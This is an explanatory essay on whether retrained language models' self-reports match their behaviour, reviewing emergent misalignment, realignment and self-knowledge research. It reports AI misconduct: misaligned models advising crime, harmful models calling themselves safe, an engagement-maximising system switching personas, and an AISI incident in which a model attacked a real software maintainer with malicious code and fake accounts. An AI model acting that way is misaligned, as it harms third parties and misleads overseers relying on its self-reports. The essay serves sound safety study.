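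In some tests, such as which school subjects models find hard, models resembled each other, so there was little private knowledge for a model to have. But in tests of whether models followed a company's policies while carrying out tasks, most of the reliable variation was specific to each model, and the models still failed to predict it.

The one consistent effect of asking models about themselves was that, where a high rate of some behaviour would be harmful, they put their own rate about 15 percentage points lower, on average, than a generic agent's. This could be deliberate concealment, so Blandfort and Pawar tried a method that survey researchers use for embarrassing questions, in which respondents say only how many statements in a list are true, not which ones. People sometimes admit more this way, but the models did not. That counts a little against concealment, though a model might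 not see the list as protection the way a person would.

The medical chatbot could therefore write "I value honesty" because assistants generally value honesty, or at least say they do. The sentence would fairly describe a typical assistant but leave out this one's unusual fault with frightened users. A man who has never counted his drinks would be doing something similar if he gave his doctor the national average.

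### Learning a description of oneself

Developers also write descriptions of particular models and train the models on them. Late in 2025 Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about the model's values. Amanda Askell of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, quickly confirmed that the document was part of the model's training (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new constitution*). In January 2026 Anthropic published the full text as a "constitution", a detailed account of the values and character it wants Claude to have.

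A model trained on such a text could state "I value honesty" as a learned fact, like "Paris is in France." But learning a description can also change what a model does. In a 2023 experiment, Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. They never showed it examples of Pangolin speaking German, but it answered in German when prompted to respond as Pangolin.

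So training a model on a description of its values could help make the description true, but it doesn't have to. If the medical chatbot's company trained it on five hundred articles about its honesty, it might become franker in general, or it might only become better at describing itself as frank. Some of the released lifers in Massachusetts learned in prison courses how to talk about discarding an old self, but no one could tell from this talk which of them would stay out of prison.

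Anthropic doesn't treat Claude's agreement as proof that the training worked. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) warn that training may give models flawed values, "possibly without even being aware of this themselves". They ask Claude not to undermine human oversight, whether or not it accepts their reasons, so that people can find and correct such flaws. They still hope Claude will endorse its values after reflection, because they think values a person has examined and endorsed hold up better under pressure.

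An online guide to the document, also titled *Claude's Constitution*, raises the problem of circularity, since Claude assesses the constitution using values that the constitution helped to instil. Suppose, for illustration, that 98 of every 100 models would endorse such a document if their training had worked, and 94 would if it had gone wrong. An endorsement would then multiply the odds that the training worked by only 98/94, or about 1.04. A refusal would be much more informative, because it would divide those odds by three. Askell and colleagues say they want to know if Claude disagrees with them, which makes sense if disagreement is this much more informative than endorsement.

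They also suggest that Claude's commitment to ethics may be partly a choice, not just an existing fact about Claude. On that view, "I value honesty" is partly a promise, like the one Rudd made to his daughter. A company deciding whether to let a chatbot advise patients still needs to predict how it will behave, and the choice has to affect what the chatbot tells patients.

### Answering in character

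After the first stage of its training, a language model only predicts text, and to predict a story it has to work out what each character would say next. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that an AI assistant is best understood as one such character. The first stage teaches the model to simulate many people, fictional figures and machines. Later training selects and refines a character they call the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character. They acknowledge that the idea predates their article.

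On this account, each training example is evidence about what kind of character the Assistant is. When researchers fine-tuned models to write insecure code, the models also began to express wishes to harm people or take over the world, a result known as *emergent misalignment*. A person who secretly puts security holes in other people's code is more likely than most to be malicious, so the training makes a malicious Assistant more likely. When researchers changed the prompts to ask openly for insecure code, training on the same code no longer had this effect, presumably because the Assistant was now following instructions.

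Researchers also found an internal pattern in a model that had become misaligned in this way, and this pattern appears when the model reads quotations from morally dubious characters too. The harmful behaviour increased when they strengthened the pattern and decreased when they weakened it.

If this account is right, a model can describe itself by working out what its character would say. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, point out that a model playing a malicious assistant could correctly call itself malicious without access to its internal states. Likewise, a model playing an honest assistant would say it values honesty.

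A language model's answers about itself can be false for reasons that have little to do with lying. One Claude model running a vending machine promised to deliver a customer's order in person and said it was wearing a blazer and tie, though it had no body. Marks and colleagues think the model was drawing on human characters and sometimes simulated the Assistant as a literal human.

False reports about values would be harder to spot. Fine-tuning could strengthen the traits that drive a character's behavior without changing how the character describes itself. Weckauff and colleagues suggest this may explain why some of their harmful models described themselves as well-behaved. The medical chatbot could have the opposite problem. Its new training may have taught it to talk like a frank doctor in general, while an older habit of soothing people still takes over when someone is frightened.

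Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant explains. At one extreme, the underlying model might have goals of its own and only be playing the Assistant. At the other, it might have no goals and just simulate the Assistant. In a case they describe between these extremes, a developer trains a system to keep users talking, and the system learns to switch characters whenever a user loses interest. Each character could truthfully say it doesn't want to keep anyone talking, even though the system as a whole is built to do so.

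The Assistant's preferences can affect what a language model writes even when nobody has asked about its values and it isn't writing as the Assistant. In one experiment, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user was tossing a coin. Heads meant that the model would get a simple probability problem, and tails that it would have to help poison a city's water. The model continued the message with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent of the time. Before its later training, it usually gave the two outcomes about equal chances. The result could mean that the model has taken on the Assistant's preferences quite generally, or that it has preferences of its own.

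### Looking inside

A model might also detect something about its own internal states and report it. Jan Betley and colleagues looked for a related ability in *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025). They trained models on examples of a behaviour, such as making risky choices or writing insecure code, without describing the behaviour in words. The models could later describe these tendencies without examples in the prompt, according to *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026).

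The models did more than repeat a description, because the training data contained none. But they did not necessarily introspect. If training on risky choices made the Assistant a bold character, the model could call itself bold in the same way that a novelist could describe a character as bold.

Jack Lindsey ran a more direct test in 2025. He recorded the internal activity associated with a particular concept, added it to a Claude model's activity, and asked the model whether it detected a planted thought. The conversation contained no clues to the answer. The best models detected and named the concept about a fifth of the time, and they almost never reported one when he had planted nothing.

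That is good evidence that some models can sometimes detect what is happening inside them. But they missed most of the planted concepts, and noticing a concept is very different from knowing one's values. Rudd might notice that he is thinking about a drink without knowing what he would do outside a pub. To know whether it values honesty, the medical chatbot would have to know how it responds to thousands of different users, including frightened ones. It might correctly detect that it is trying to be accurate in the current conversation and wrongly conclude that it always tries to be.

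Later work suggests that any such access tells models little about how they will act. Blandfort and Pawar gave models records of some of their own past behaviour and asked them to predict the rest. A separate model with the same records predicted better, and the models did no better with their own records than with another model's. These results don't contradict Lindsey, who tested whether models could detect a momentary state.

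### How models differ from people

Rudd's hopes may have led him to think too well of himself. A model can give flattering answers about itself even if it has no self-esteem to protect, because it has learned from descriptions of good assistants and its developer has rewarded it for sounding like one.

| | A person such as Rudd | A language model |
|---|---|---|
| **Why the answer may flatter** | He wants to think well of himself and to get out | It has learned how a good assistant describes itself |
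| **Memory of the earlier self** | Patchy, and often harsher than the facts | Possibly none |
| **Asking again** | He remembers his last answer | Each new conversation can start afresh |
| **Checking the starting point** | Old records and other people's memories | A saved copy of the earlier version can answer today |
| **Looking inside** | Says little about his values so far | Researchers can measure and alter internal activity, but can't yet reliably read values from it |

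The lack of memory makes "I have changed" an odd thing for a model to say. Conway and Ross's students misremembered how they had started, but the medical chatbot may not remember how it started at all. If it writes that it used to give bad advice and now gives good advice, the claim may come from its training documents, something the user said, or the many human stories of reform it has read.

The chatbot's developer can make up for this in a way that no prison can. If the company kept a copy of the chatbot from before the fine-tuning, it can put the same thousand questions from frightened users to both versions and count the bad answers. It can also easily repeat questions. Vaugrante and colleagues put each type of question about intentions to their models 500 times, whereas a parole board would learn little about Rudd's values by asking him the same question 500 times.

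Developers could also use identical copies of a model to run an experiment that nobody can run on prisoners, in which subjects are randomly assigned to believe that they have changed. They could train half of the copies on documents saying that the copies had become honest, train the rest on unrelated documents, and compare how often each group misled people. The Pangolin result suggests that the documents could make some difference. A difference between the groups would not show that the same is true of people.

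### Should we call it self-deception?

There is a reasonable case for applying the word "self-deception" to models. On Alfred Mele's theory, self-deception needs no plan and no hidden knowledge of the truth, and models do lean towards flattering answers about themselves. A closer parallel is von Hippel and Trivers's theory that people deceive themselves because sincere speakers are more persuasive. If developers reward models for convincing people that they are safe, and penalise them when they are caught lying, training could favour models that represent themselves as better than they are.

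If the persona selection account is right, a model could presumably also simulate an assistant who deceives itself, since novels and memoirs are full of people who deceive themselves. Marks and colleagues think it makes sense to talk about the Assistant's beliefs and goals, even if it is risky to talk that way about the underlying model.

But Mele's theory requires a motive that biases how someone handles evidence, and most of the explanations here don't involve one. The medical chatbot may never have weighed any evidence about frightened users. If it gave a stock description of an AI assistant, its error is closer to Davidson's when he mistook his guide Helen for a man. The flattery could come from the developer's choices in training, but the developer wanting a good product isn't the same as the chatbot wanting to be good.

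Donald Davidson's own theory of self-deception is even more demanding, because the self-deceiver must still think the evidence points against their belief. Researchers could look for this, at least in a model, by checking whether the chatbot internally represented its answers to frightened users as misleading, and whether this caused it to represent itself as honest. Nobody has shown this in a model making claims about its own reform, so "mistaken self-report" is the safer description for now.

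Whether the company calls this self-deception affects what it does next. If the chatbot were deceiving itself in Davidson's sense, patiently asking it about frightened users might bring out what it already represented. If it is only describing a typical assistant, further questions about its values will produce the same description, and the company would do better to write to it posing as a frightened patient and read the replies.

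## Do retrained models' reports about themselves match what they do?

Retrained models' reports about themselves match their behaviour only roughly. When researchers train a language model into bad behaviour and then retrain it on good examples, it usually describes itself as worse after the first step and better after the second. But some retrained models' descriptions of themselves have recovered much more than their behaviour, and some harmful models have described themselves as safe every time they were asked. The retraining can also be narrower, or easier to undo, than a quick test suggests.

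### How a model goes bad and comes back

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues discovered *emergent misalignment*, bad behaviour that spreads beyond the subject of a model's training, in models trained on insecure code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that training on wrong answers about many other subjects can cause it too. For example, they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 wrong answers about car maintenance. When they then told it that they needed money quickly, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

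Training on wrong answers about health, law, personal finance and even maths had similar effects. Subtle mistakes did slightly more damage than absurd ones. The model became misaligned when only a quarter of the health answers it was trained on were wrong, so a developer who fails to check its data could cause the problem by accident.

*Realignment* is a second round of fine-tuning on good examples, meant to undo the harm done by the first. Wang and colleagues took a copy of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code. This removed almost all the misaligned answers on their main test. Training on a similar amount of correct but unrelated health advice worked nearly as well.

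The company in the hypothetical medical chatbot example did something similar when it fine-tuned the chatbot on frank answers. It then asked the chatbot what it valued. To find out how accurate such an answer is, researchers have to ask models about themselves at each stage and compare the answers with what the models do.

### Self-ratings before and after retraining

Vaugrante and colleagues did this with the three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They misaligned one copy of each with 800 wrong answers to trivia questions, and another with 6,000 pieces of insecure code. Then they retrained every copy on correct answers to the same questions, or on secure code. Counting the three originals, this gave them 15 models to compare. They measured three things, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

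- *Harmful behaviour.* The researchers gave each model 320 prompts designed to provoke it, such as a request for help forging a diploma. They collected ten answers to each prompt, had GPT-4.1 score them for harm, and kept only the worst.
- *Stated intentions.* The models chose between two options in imaginary situations. One question asked whether they would rather avoid harm as a side effect of their actions, or accept it if it served their goals.
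- *Self-ratings.* The models said how harmful they were in four ways, including a plain choice between "harmless" and "harmful". In the oddest version, the prompt laid down that harmless agents answer in French and harmful ones in German, and then asked an unrelated question.

The models' self-ratings broadly followed their behaviour, although the prompts contained no examples of what they had done. Across the 15 models, the rank correlation between self-ratings and behaviour was 0.79, where 1 would mean that both put the models in the same order. The correlation between stated intentions and behaviour was higher, at 0.90.

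The average scores for the models trained on trivia are less reassuring:

| | Harmful behaviour | Stated harmful intentions | Self-rated harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original models** | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| **After wrong trivia** | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| **After correct trivia** | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| **Share of the rise undone** | 44% | 90% | 80% |

The 0.43 and the 0.14 come from scales that measure different things, and keeping the worst of ten answers pushes the behaviour score up. A model that gives a harmful answer one time in twenty will give at least one harmful answer in ten tries about 40 percent of the time. The two numbers therefore don't show that the retrained models thought they were three times better than they were.

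Comparing the retrained models with the originals is fairer, because the originals show where each scale starts. Wrong trivia raised harmful behaviour by 0.64, and retraining reversed 0.28 of that, or 44 percent. But retraining reversed 80 percent of the rise in self-rated harm and 90 percent of the rise in stated harmful intentions.

Worst-of-ten scoring could still exaggerate the gap between the models' self-ratings and their behaviour. If the behaviour scores are roughly the chances of at least one harmful answer in ten tries, then about 12 percent of single answers would have been harmful after training on the wrong trivia and 5.5 percent after retraining, compared with 0.7 percent originally. By that estimate, retraining undid about 57 percent of the damage, more than the 44 percent given by worst-of-ten scoring but still well below what the models' self-ratings implied.

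Most of the shortfall came from the two smaller models:

| Models trained on trivia | Largest | Middle | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful behaviour, original** | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| **Harmful behaviour, after wrong trivia** | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| **Harmful behaviour, after correct trivia** | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| **Stated harmful intentions, after correct trivia** | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
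| **Self-rated harm, after correct trivia** | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.17 |

The largest GPT-4.1 model recovered most of the way, and its reports about itself were only a little too favourable. The smallest almost always chose the harmless option when asked about its intentions, although its behaviour had barely improved. Three sizes of one model from April 2025 are too little evidence to tell whether larger and newer models would all recover as well as the largest did.

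The smallest model's report about itself is probably the closest example yet of a sincere but mistaken claim of reform by a machine. Its retraining data consisted of correct answers to trivia questions, so nobody had taught it to say that it was harmless. Perhaps the retraining restored an AI assistant's usual description of itself more easily than it restored good behaviour. But Vaugrante and colleagues did not look inside the models, so they can't rule out that this one internally represented itself as harmful and said otherwise.

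A questionnaire about moral values gave a similar result. The models rated how well statements about values such as caring for others described their opinions. On a scale from −0.5 (most caring) to 0.5 (least caring), the original models averaged −0.43. Wrong trivia moved the average to 0.15, and retraining moved it to −0.47, slightly more caring than the original. These answers alone would have suggested that the repair was complete. The results for some other values, such as purity, were too erratic to say much about.

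The models trained on code did not show the same gap. Insecure code had done less damage, raising average harmful behaviour to 0.39. Retraining undid about 47 percent of that rise but only about 38 percent of the rise in self-rated harm, so the models' self-ratings, if anything, slightly understated their improvement. Their stated intentions still recovered more than their behaviour. The smallest model chose harmful options less than half as often after retraining, although its behaviour had not improved at all.

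### Which retrained model is safe?

A developer who has just retrained several models wants to know which of them it can release, and the correlation of 0.79 is also less helpful for that than it sounds. It includes original models that did almost nothing harmful and misaligned models that did a great deal, and those are easy to tell apart.

Among the six retrained models, the published self-ratings and behaviour scores have a rank correlation of only about 0.4, which could easily be chance with so few models. The most harmful of the six, the smallest trivia model, scored 0.60 for behaviour but rated itself 0.17. The smallest code model scored 0.23 and rated itself 0.31, so a developer choosing between these two by self-rating would have released the more harmful one.

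A parole board can correct for prisoners' overly optimistic forecasts if most of them are off by a similar amount. The retrained models' reports are harder to correct, because the size and even the direction of the error depended on what had misaligned the models, and a developer who finds a fault may not know which training examples caused it.

### Harmful models that identify as safe

Weckauff and colleagues found a sharper mismatch before any repair. They made six harmful versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B model by fine-tuning each on bad examples from one area. They then showed each version descriptions of two AI systems, one cautious and one harmful, and asked which it resembled more.

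The versions trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice and dangerous sports advice chose the harmful system in 96 to 100 percent of trials. The versions trained on insecure code, bad legal advice and bad security advice chose the safe system every time. Yet when the researchers asked 350 provocative questions ten times each, the security version gave at least one harmful answer to 97 percent of the questions, the legal version to 92 percent and the code version to 65 percent.

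A different test gave the same split. The researchers took one of a version's real answers, wrote an opposite answer to the same question, and asked the version which it would be more likely to give. The code version picked its real answer 97 percent of the time when that answer was harmless, but only 14 percent of the time when it was harmful. The financial version picked its real answer 99 percent of the time when it was harmful, but tended to pick the opposite answer when its real one was harmless. Since it gave plenty of harmless answers, it also described itself inaccurately, as more harmful than it was.

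Weckauff and colleagues repeated both tests on versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. The same three subjects produced models that identified as safe almost every time. Nobody yet knows what the three subjects have in common.

The idea that a model plays a character explains why the other versions described their own behaviour accurately, but it explains less well why a model that gives harmful legal advice calls itself safe. The researchers respond that training may change how a character behaves without changing how it describes itself.

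They found some support for this inside the models. They compared how a model's internal activity shifts when it gives a harmful answer instead of a harmless one with how it shifts when the model rates itself as bad instead of good. In all six versions, the directions of these two shifts were almost at right angles, so activity could shift along one without shifting much along the other. This evidence is preliminary. Internal activity has thousands of dimensions, and with that many, almost any two unrelated directions are nearly at right angles. The result is what one would expect if behaviour and self-rating were largely unrelated, but it doesn't show that the model has any special mechanism for separating them.

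In another experiment, they first trained models to claim to be conscious, then trained them on bad advice. These models rated themselves as more misaligned than models trained only on the bad advice, but they gave harmful answers about as often.

These results conflict less with those of Vaugrante and colleagues than they seem to. Both teams used the same kind of self-rating scale. The three Qwen versions that always identified as safe when choosing between two descriptions rated themselves between 0.28 and 0.41 for misalignment, whereas the original model rated itself 0.04. Their self-ratings had therefore moved in the right direction, although their choices didn't show it.

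A company that asks its chatbot whether it is safe or harmful could therefore get the answer "safe" from a model with serious problems. It would do better to ask both the chatbot and a copy saved before the training to rate how harmful they are on a finer scale. Any higher rating from the retrained chatbot should be treated as a warning, but the lack of one would be much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

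### Models that nobody had made worse

Emergent misalignment is an extreme change, and most models that a developer has to judge are closer to normal. Blandfort and Pawar studied twelve ordinary models. They described kinds of situations and asked each model how often it would misbehave in them. The answers were almost useless for predicting the model's behaviour, with an average correlation of only 0.04. Its answers about capable AI agents in general predicted its behaviour at least as well, with a correlation of 0.16.

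The models' self-reports were most skewed in their favour in a test of dangerous tendencies, where they understated the models' rates of misbehaviour by 42 percentage points on average. More advanced models' self-reports were not detectably more accurate.

In the test of how often models give up correct answers when a user objects, Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would do so 0 percent of the time in every school subject. This was wrong, and a uniform prediction could not show in which subjects the model was most likely to give way. The average behaviour of other models predicted this better than Llama did, even when Llama could see the exact questions.

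The two teams tested different kinds of self-knowledge. Vaugrante and colleagues compared models with one another, and some of those models had changed enormously. Blandfort and Pawar asked each model where its own weak spots were. A model might be able to report that it has become much worse, but not which users will trigger its worst behavior. The medical chatbot's company needs the second kind of self-knowledge, because the problem arises only when a user is frightened.

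A model can also judge an action correctly and do it anyway. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was evaluating models' hacking skills. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute gives models open internet access in such tests and switches off some safety filters. This time, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and set up fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted.

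The institute replayed the scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which it published in October. The model attacked no less often when researchers told it that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. But when they asked it separately about such an attack, it often said that attacking would be harmful.

This was not a retraining study, and with the filters off, the model probably attacked more often than it would in ordinary use. The result is still a serious problem for anyone who hopes to check a model's values by asking it moral questions, because the model often gave the right answer and the answer made no evident difference to what it did. Unlike the model, Bart, Tom and the other Dutch ex-prisoners had months between the interview and the crime in which their circumstances could change.

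### How long does retraining last?

A report that is accurate today can also go out of date. A retrained model doesn't slip back by itself, because its weights stay the same until somebody trains it again. But developers update their models often, and their customers may fine-tune them further. Users will also put the model in situations that its developer never tested, so its good behaviour has to hold up there as well as after new training.

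The evidence on new situations is fairly encouraging. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) built twelve sets of training data by combining three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, criticising and summarising). They misaligned models with bad examples from one set, retrained them with good examples from each set in turn, and tested them on 240 prompts about a much wider range of topics.

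Misalignment spread unevenly and was usually worst when the test used the same task as the bad examples. Realignment depended much less on the task. Good examples from most of the sets brought misaligned answers close to zero, whichever task had caused the misalignment.

That result came from a very different test than the 0.43 that remained in Vaugrante and colleagues' trivia models, so it may not be as much better as it sounds. Askin and colleagues counted the share of all answers that were both clearly misaligned and coherent, while Vaugrante and colleagues provoked the models and kept only the worst of ten answers, so a model could pass one test and do badly on the other.

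The choice of questions also matters. Askin and colleagues point out that some prompts have few harmful answers that make sense. For instance, it is hard to give dangerous advice while summarising a passage about mathematics, but easy when someone asks whether to put all their savings into one company. A retrained model that faced only the first kind of question would look thoroughly reformed, as Rudd did in prison, where he had no opportunity to rob shops.

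Wang and colleagues found that every kind of bad behaviour on a broader set of tests declined during retraining, but some kinds had not returned to their original levels by the end. The model retrained on health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Good examples from another subject may suppress the broader bad behaviour while leaving much of the original fault in place. That would be a problem for the medical chatbot's company, because its examples of frank answers included none to frightened users. Wang and colleagues also warn that quick repairs may not work for other kinds of misalignment.

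### Bad, good and bad again

The evidence on new training is more worrying. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained one model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, the safe training seemed to have a lasting effect. About 40 examples of safe advice were enough to cut misalignment sharply, and the second round of risky advice hardly affected the model.

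The researchers then noticed that the safe answers in their data were much longer than the risky ones. When they shortened the safe answers to match and reran the experiment, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and the second round of bad advice now misaligned the model. The apparently lasting reform had largely been a side effect of answer length.

A company could easily make the same mistake. Frank medical answers are often longer than reassuring ones because they explain what might be wrong and when to see a doctor. If the chatbot improved mainly because its new examples were long, the improvement might not last through the next round of training, which could well use short ones.

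Rao and colleagues tested only one base model, with eight questions asked fifty times each, so other teams should repeat the work before anyone relies on it heavily. They did see similar trends with medical advice. They also looked for a sudden turn in the model's internal numbers that earlier researchers had linked to the start of misalignment. The turn appeared in the first phase of training but not in later ones, so a developer could not have used it to spot a relapse.

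Repeated repair may also gradually degrade a model. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately removed and restored a model's safety training five times. Each repair worked well, but the model tended to be slightly less safe after later repairs than after earlier ones. The attempts to make it unsafe also became less effective, and its general abilities declined a little. The researchers suspect these trends would eventually level off.

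They trained the model directly to comply with unsafe requests, so their method differed from emergent misalignment. They also found that some kinds of safety training made a model less safe if it had resisted the original attack, so a developer who retrains a healthy model as a precaution should test it again afterwards.

All these studies tracked the models' behaviour from round to round. An obvious next experiment is to also ask the models to rate themselves after each round. If the self-ratings returned to zero each time while the behaviour slowly got worse, a developer who relied on the ratings would miss the decline.

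### Can developers train models to own up?

Since models' reports about themselves are unreliable, developers could try to improve them directly. Weckauff and colleagues mention two attempts. One trains a model to produce a separate "confession" about its misbehaviour. The other fine-tunes a model on honest self-reports, which has also led the model to admit hidden objectives it was pursuing.

Some models mention a change in themselves without such training. Wang and colleagues rewarded reasoning models for giving bad advice or writing insecure code. These models write out their thinking before they answer, and in that thinking they sometimes mentioned, without being asked, that they were playing a different character, such as a "bad boy persona".

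A model's confession can be easier to check than a claim about its values. The confession can concern a particular answer that the developer can read, whereas a claim such as "I value honesty" covers every conversation the model will ever have.

But a model has to recognise a fault before it can confess it. Weckauff and colleagues showed their six harmful versions of Qwen their own answers and asked how harmful a safety evaluator would find each one. The models rated their harmful answers too low and their harmless answers too high, perhaps simply because they were unsure and kept to the middle of the scale. Their ratings were only slightly more accurate than the guesses they made before answering. Training in confession might have helped, but they had received none.

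Training a model to confess would also depend on what its trainers notice. Suppose the medical chatbot's company rewards it for admitting when it has invented facts or skipped instructions. The chatbot might learn to admit both reliably but not mention that it had soothed a frightened user who should have gone to hospital, because neither it nor its trainers counted that as misbehaviour. Its other confessions would then make it seem more trustworthy than it was.

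Another approach is to train a model to predict its own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour in tests. The models learned to predict the behaviour in those records, but the training also changed how they behaved.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the medical chatbot plays down symptoms in 30 percent of its conversations with frightened users, and the company trains it to report that rate. If the extra training lowers the actual rate to 20 percent, the chatbot's report of 30 percent is now wrong, because it describes the version the company tested earlier. The company can measure again and train it to report 20 percent, but that training may also change the rate. The reported and actual rates may or may not converge after a few rounds.

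The improvement was also narrow. Models that learned to state how often they misbehaved in various kinds of situation did not get better at predicting those rates when shown the exact test questions, and models that learned to predict their answers to single prompts did not get better at describing their general tendencies.

Blandfort and Pawar offer a plausible explanation. The computation that produces a model's answer to one prompt contains whatever determines that answer, so training can connect a report to that computation. But how often the model plays down symptoms across thousands of conversations isn't contained in any single computation. Training can teach the model that figure only as a memorized fact, and the figure becomes wrong when the behaviour changes.

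They suggest that a model could describe itself accurately without introspection if it could consult an up-to-date record of its own behaviour. The medical chatbot could then truthfully tell the company that it still misleads one frightened user in five. But the company would have had to run the tests that produced the record, so it could read the results directly.
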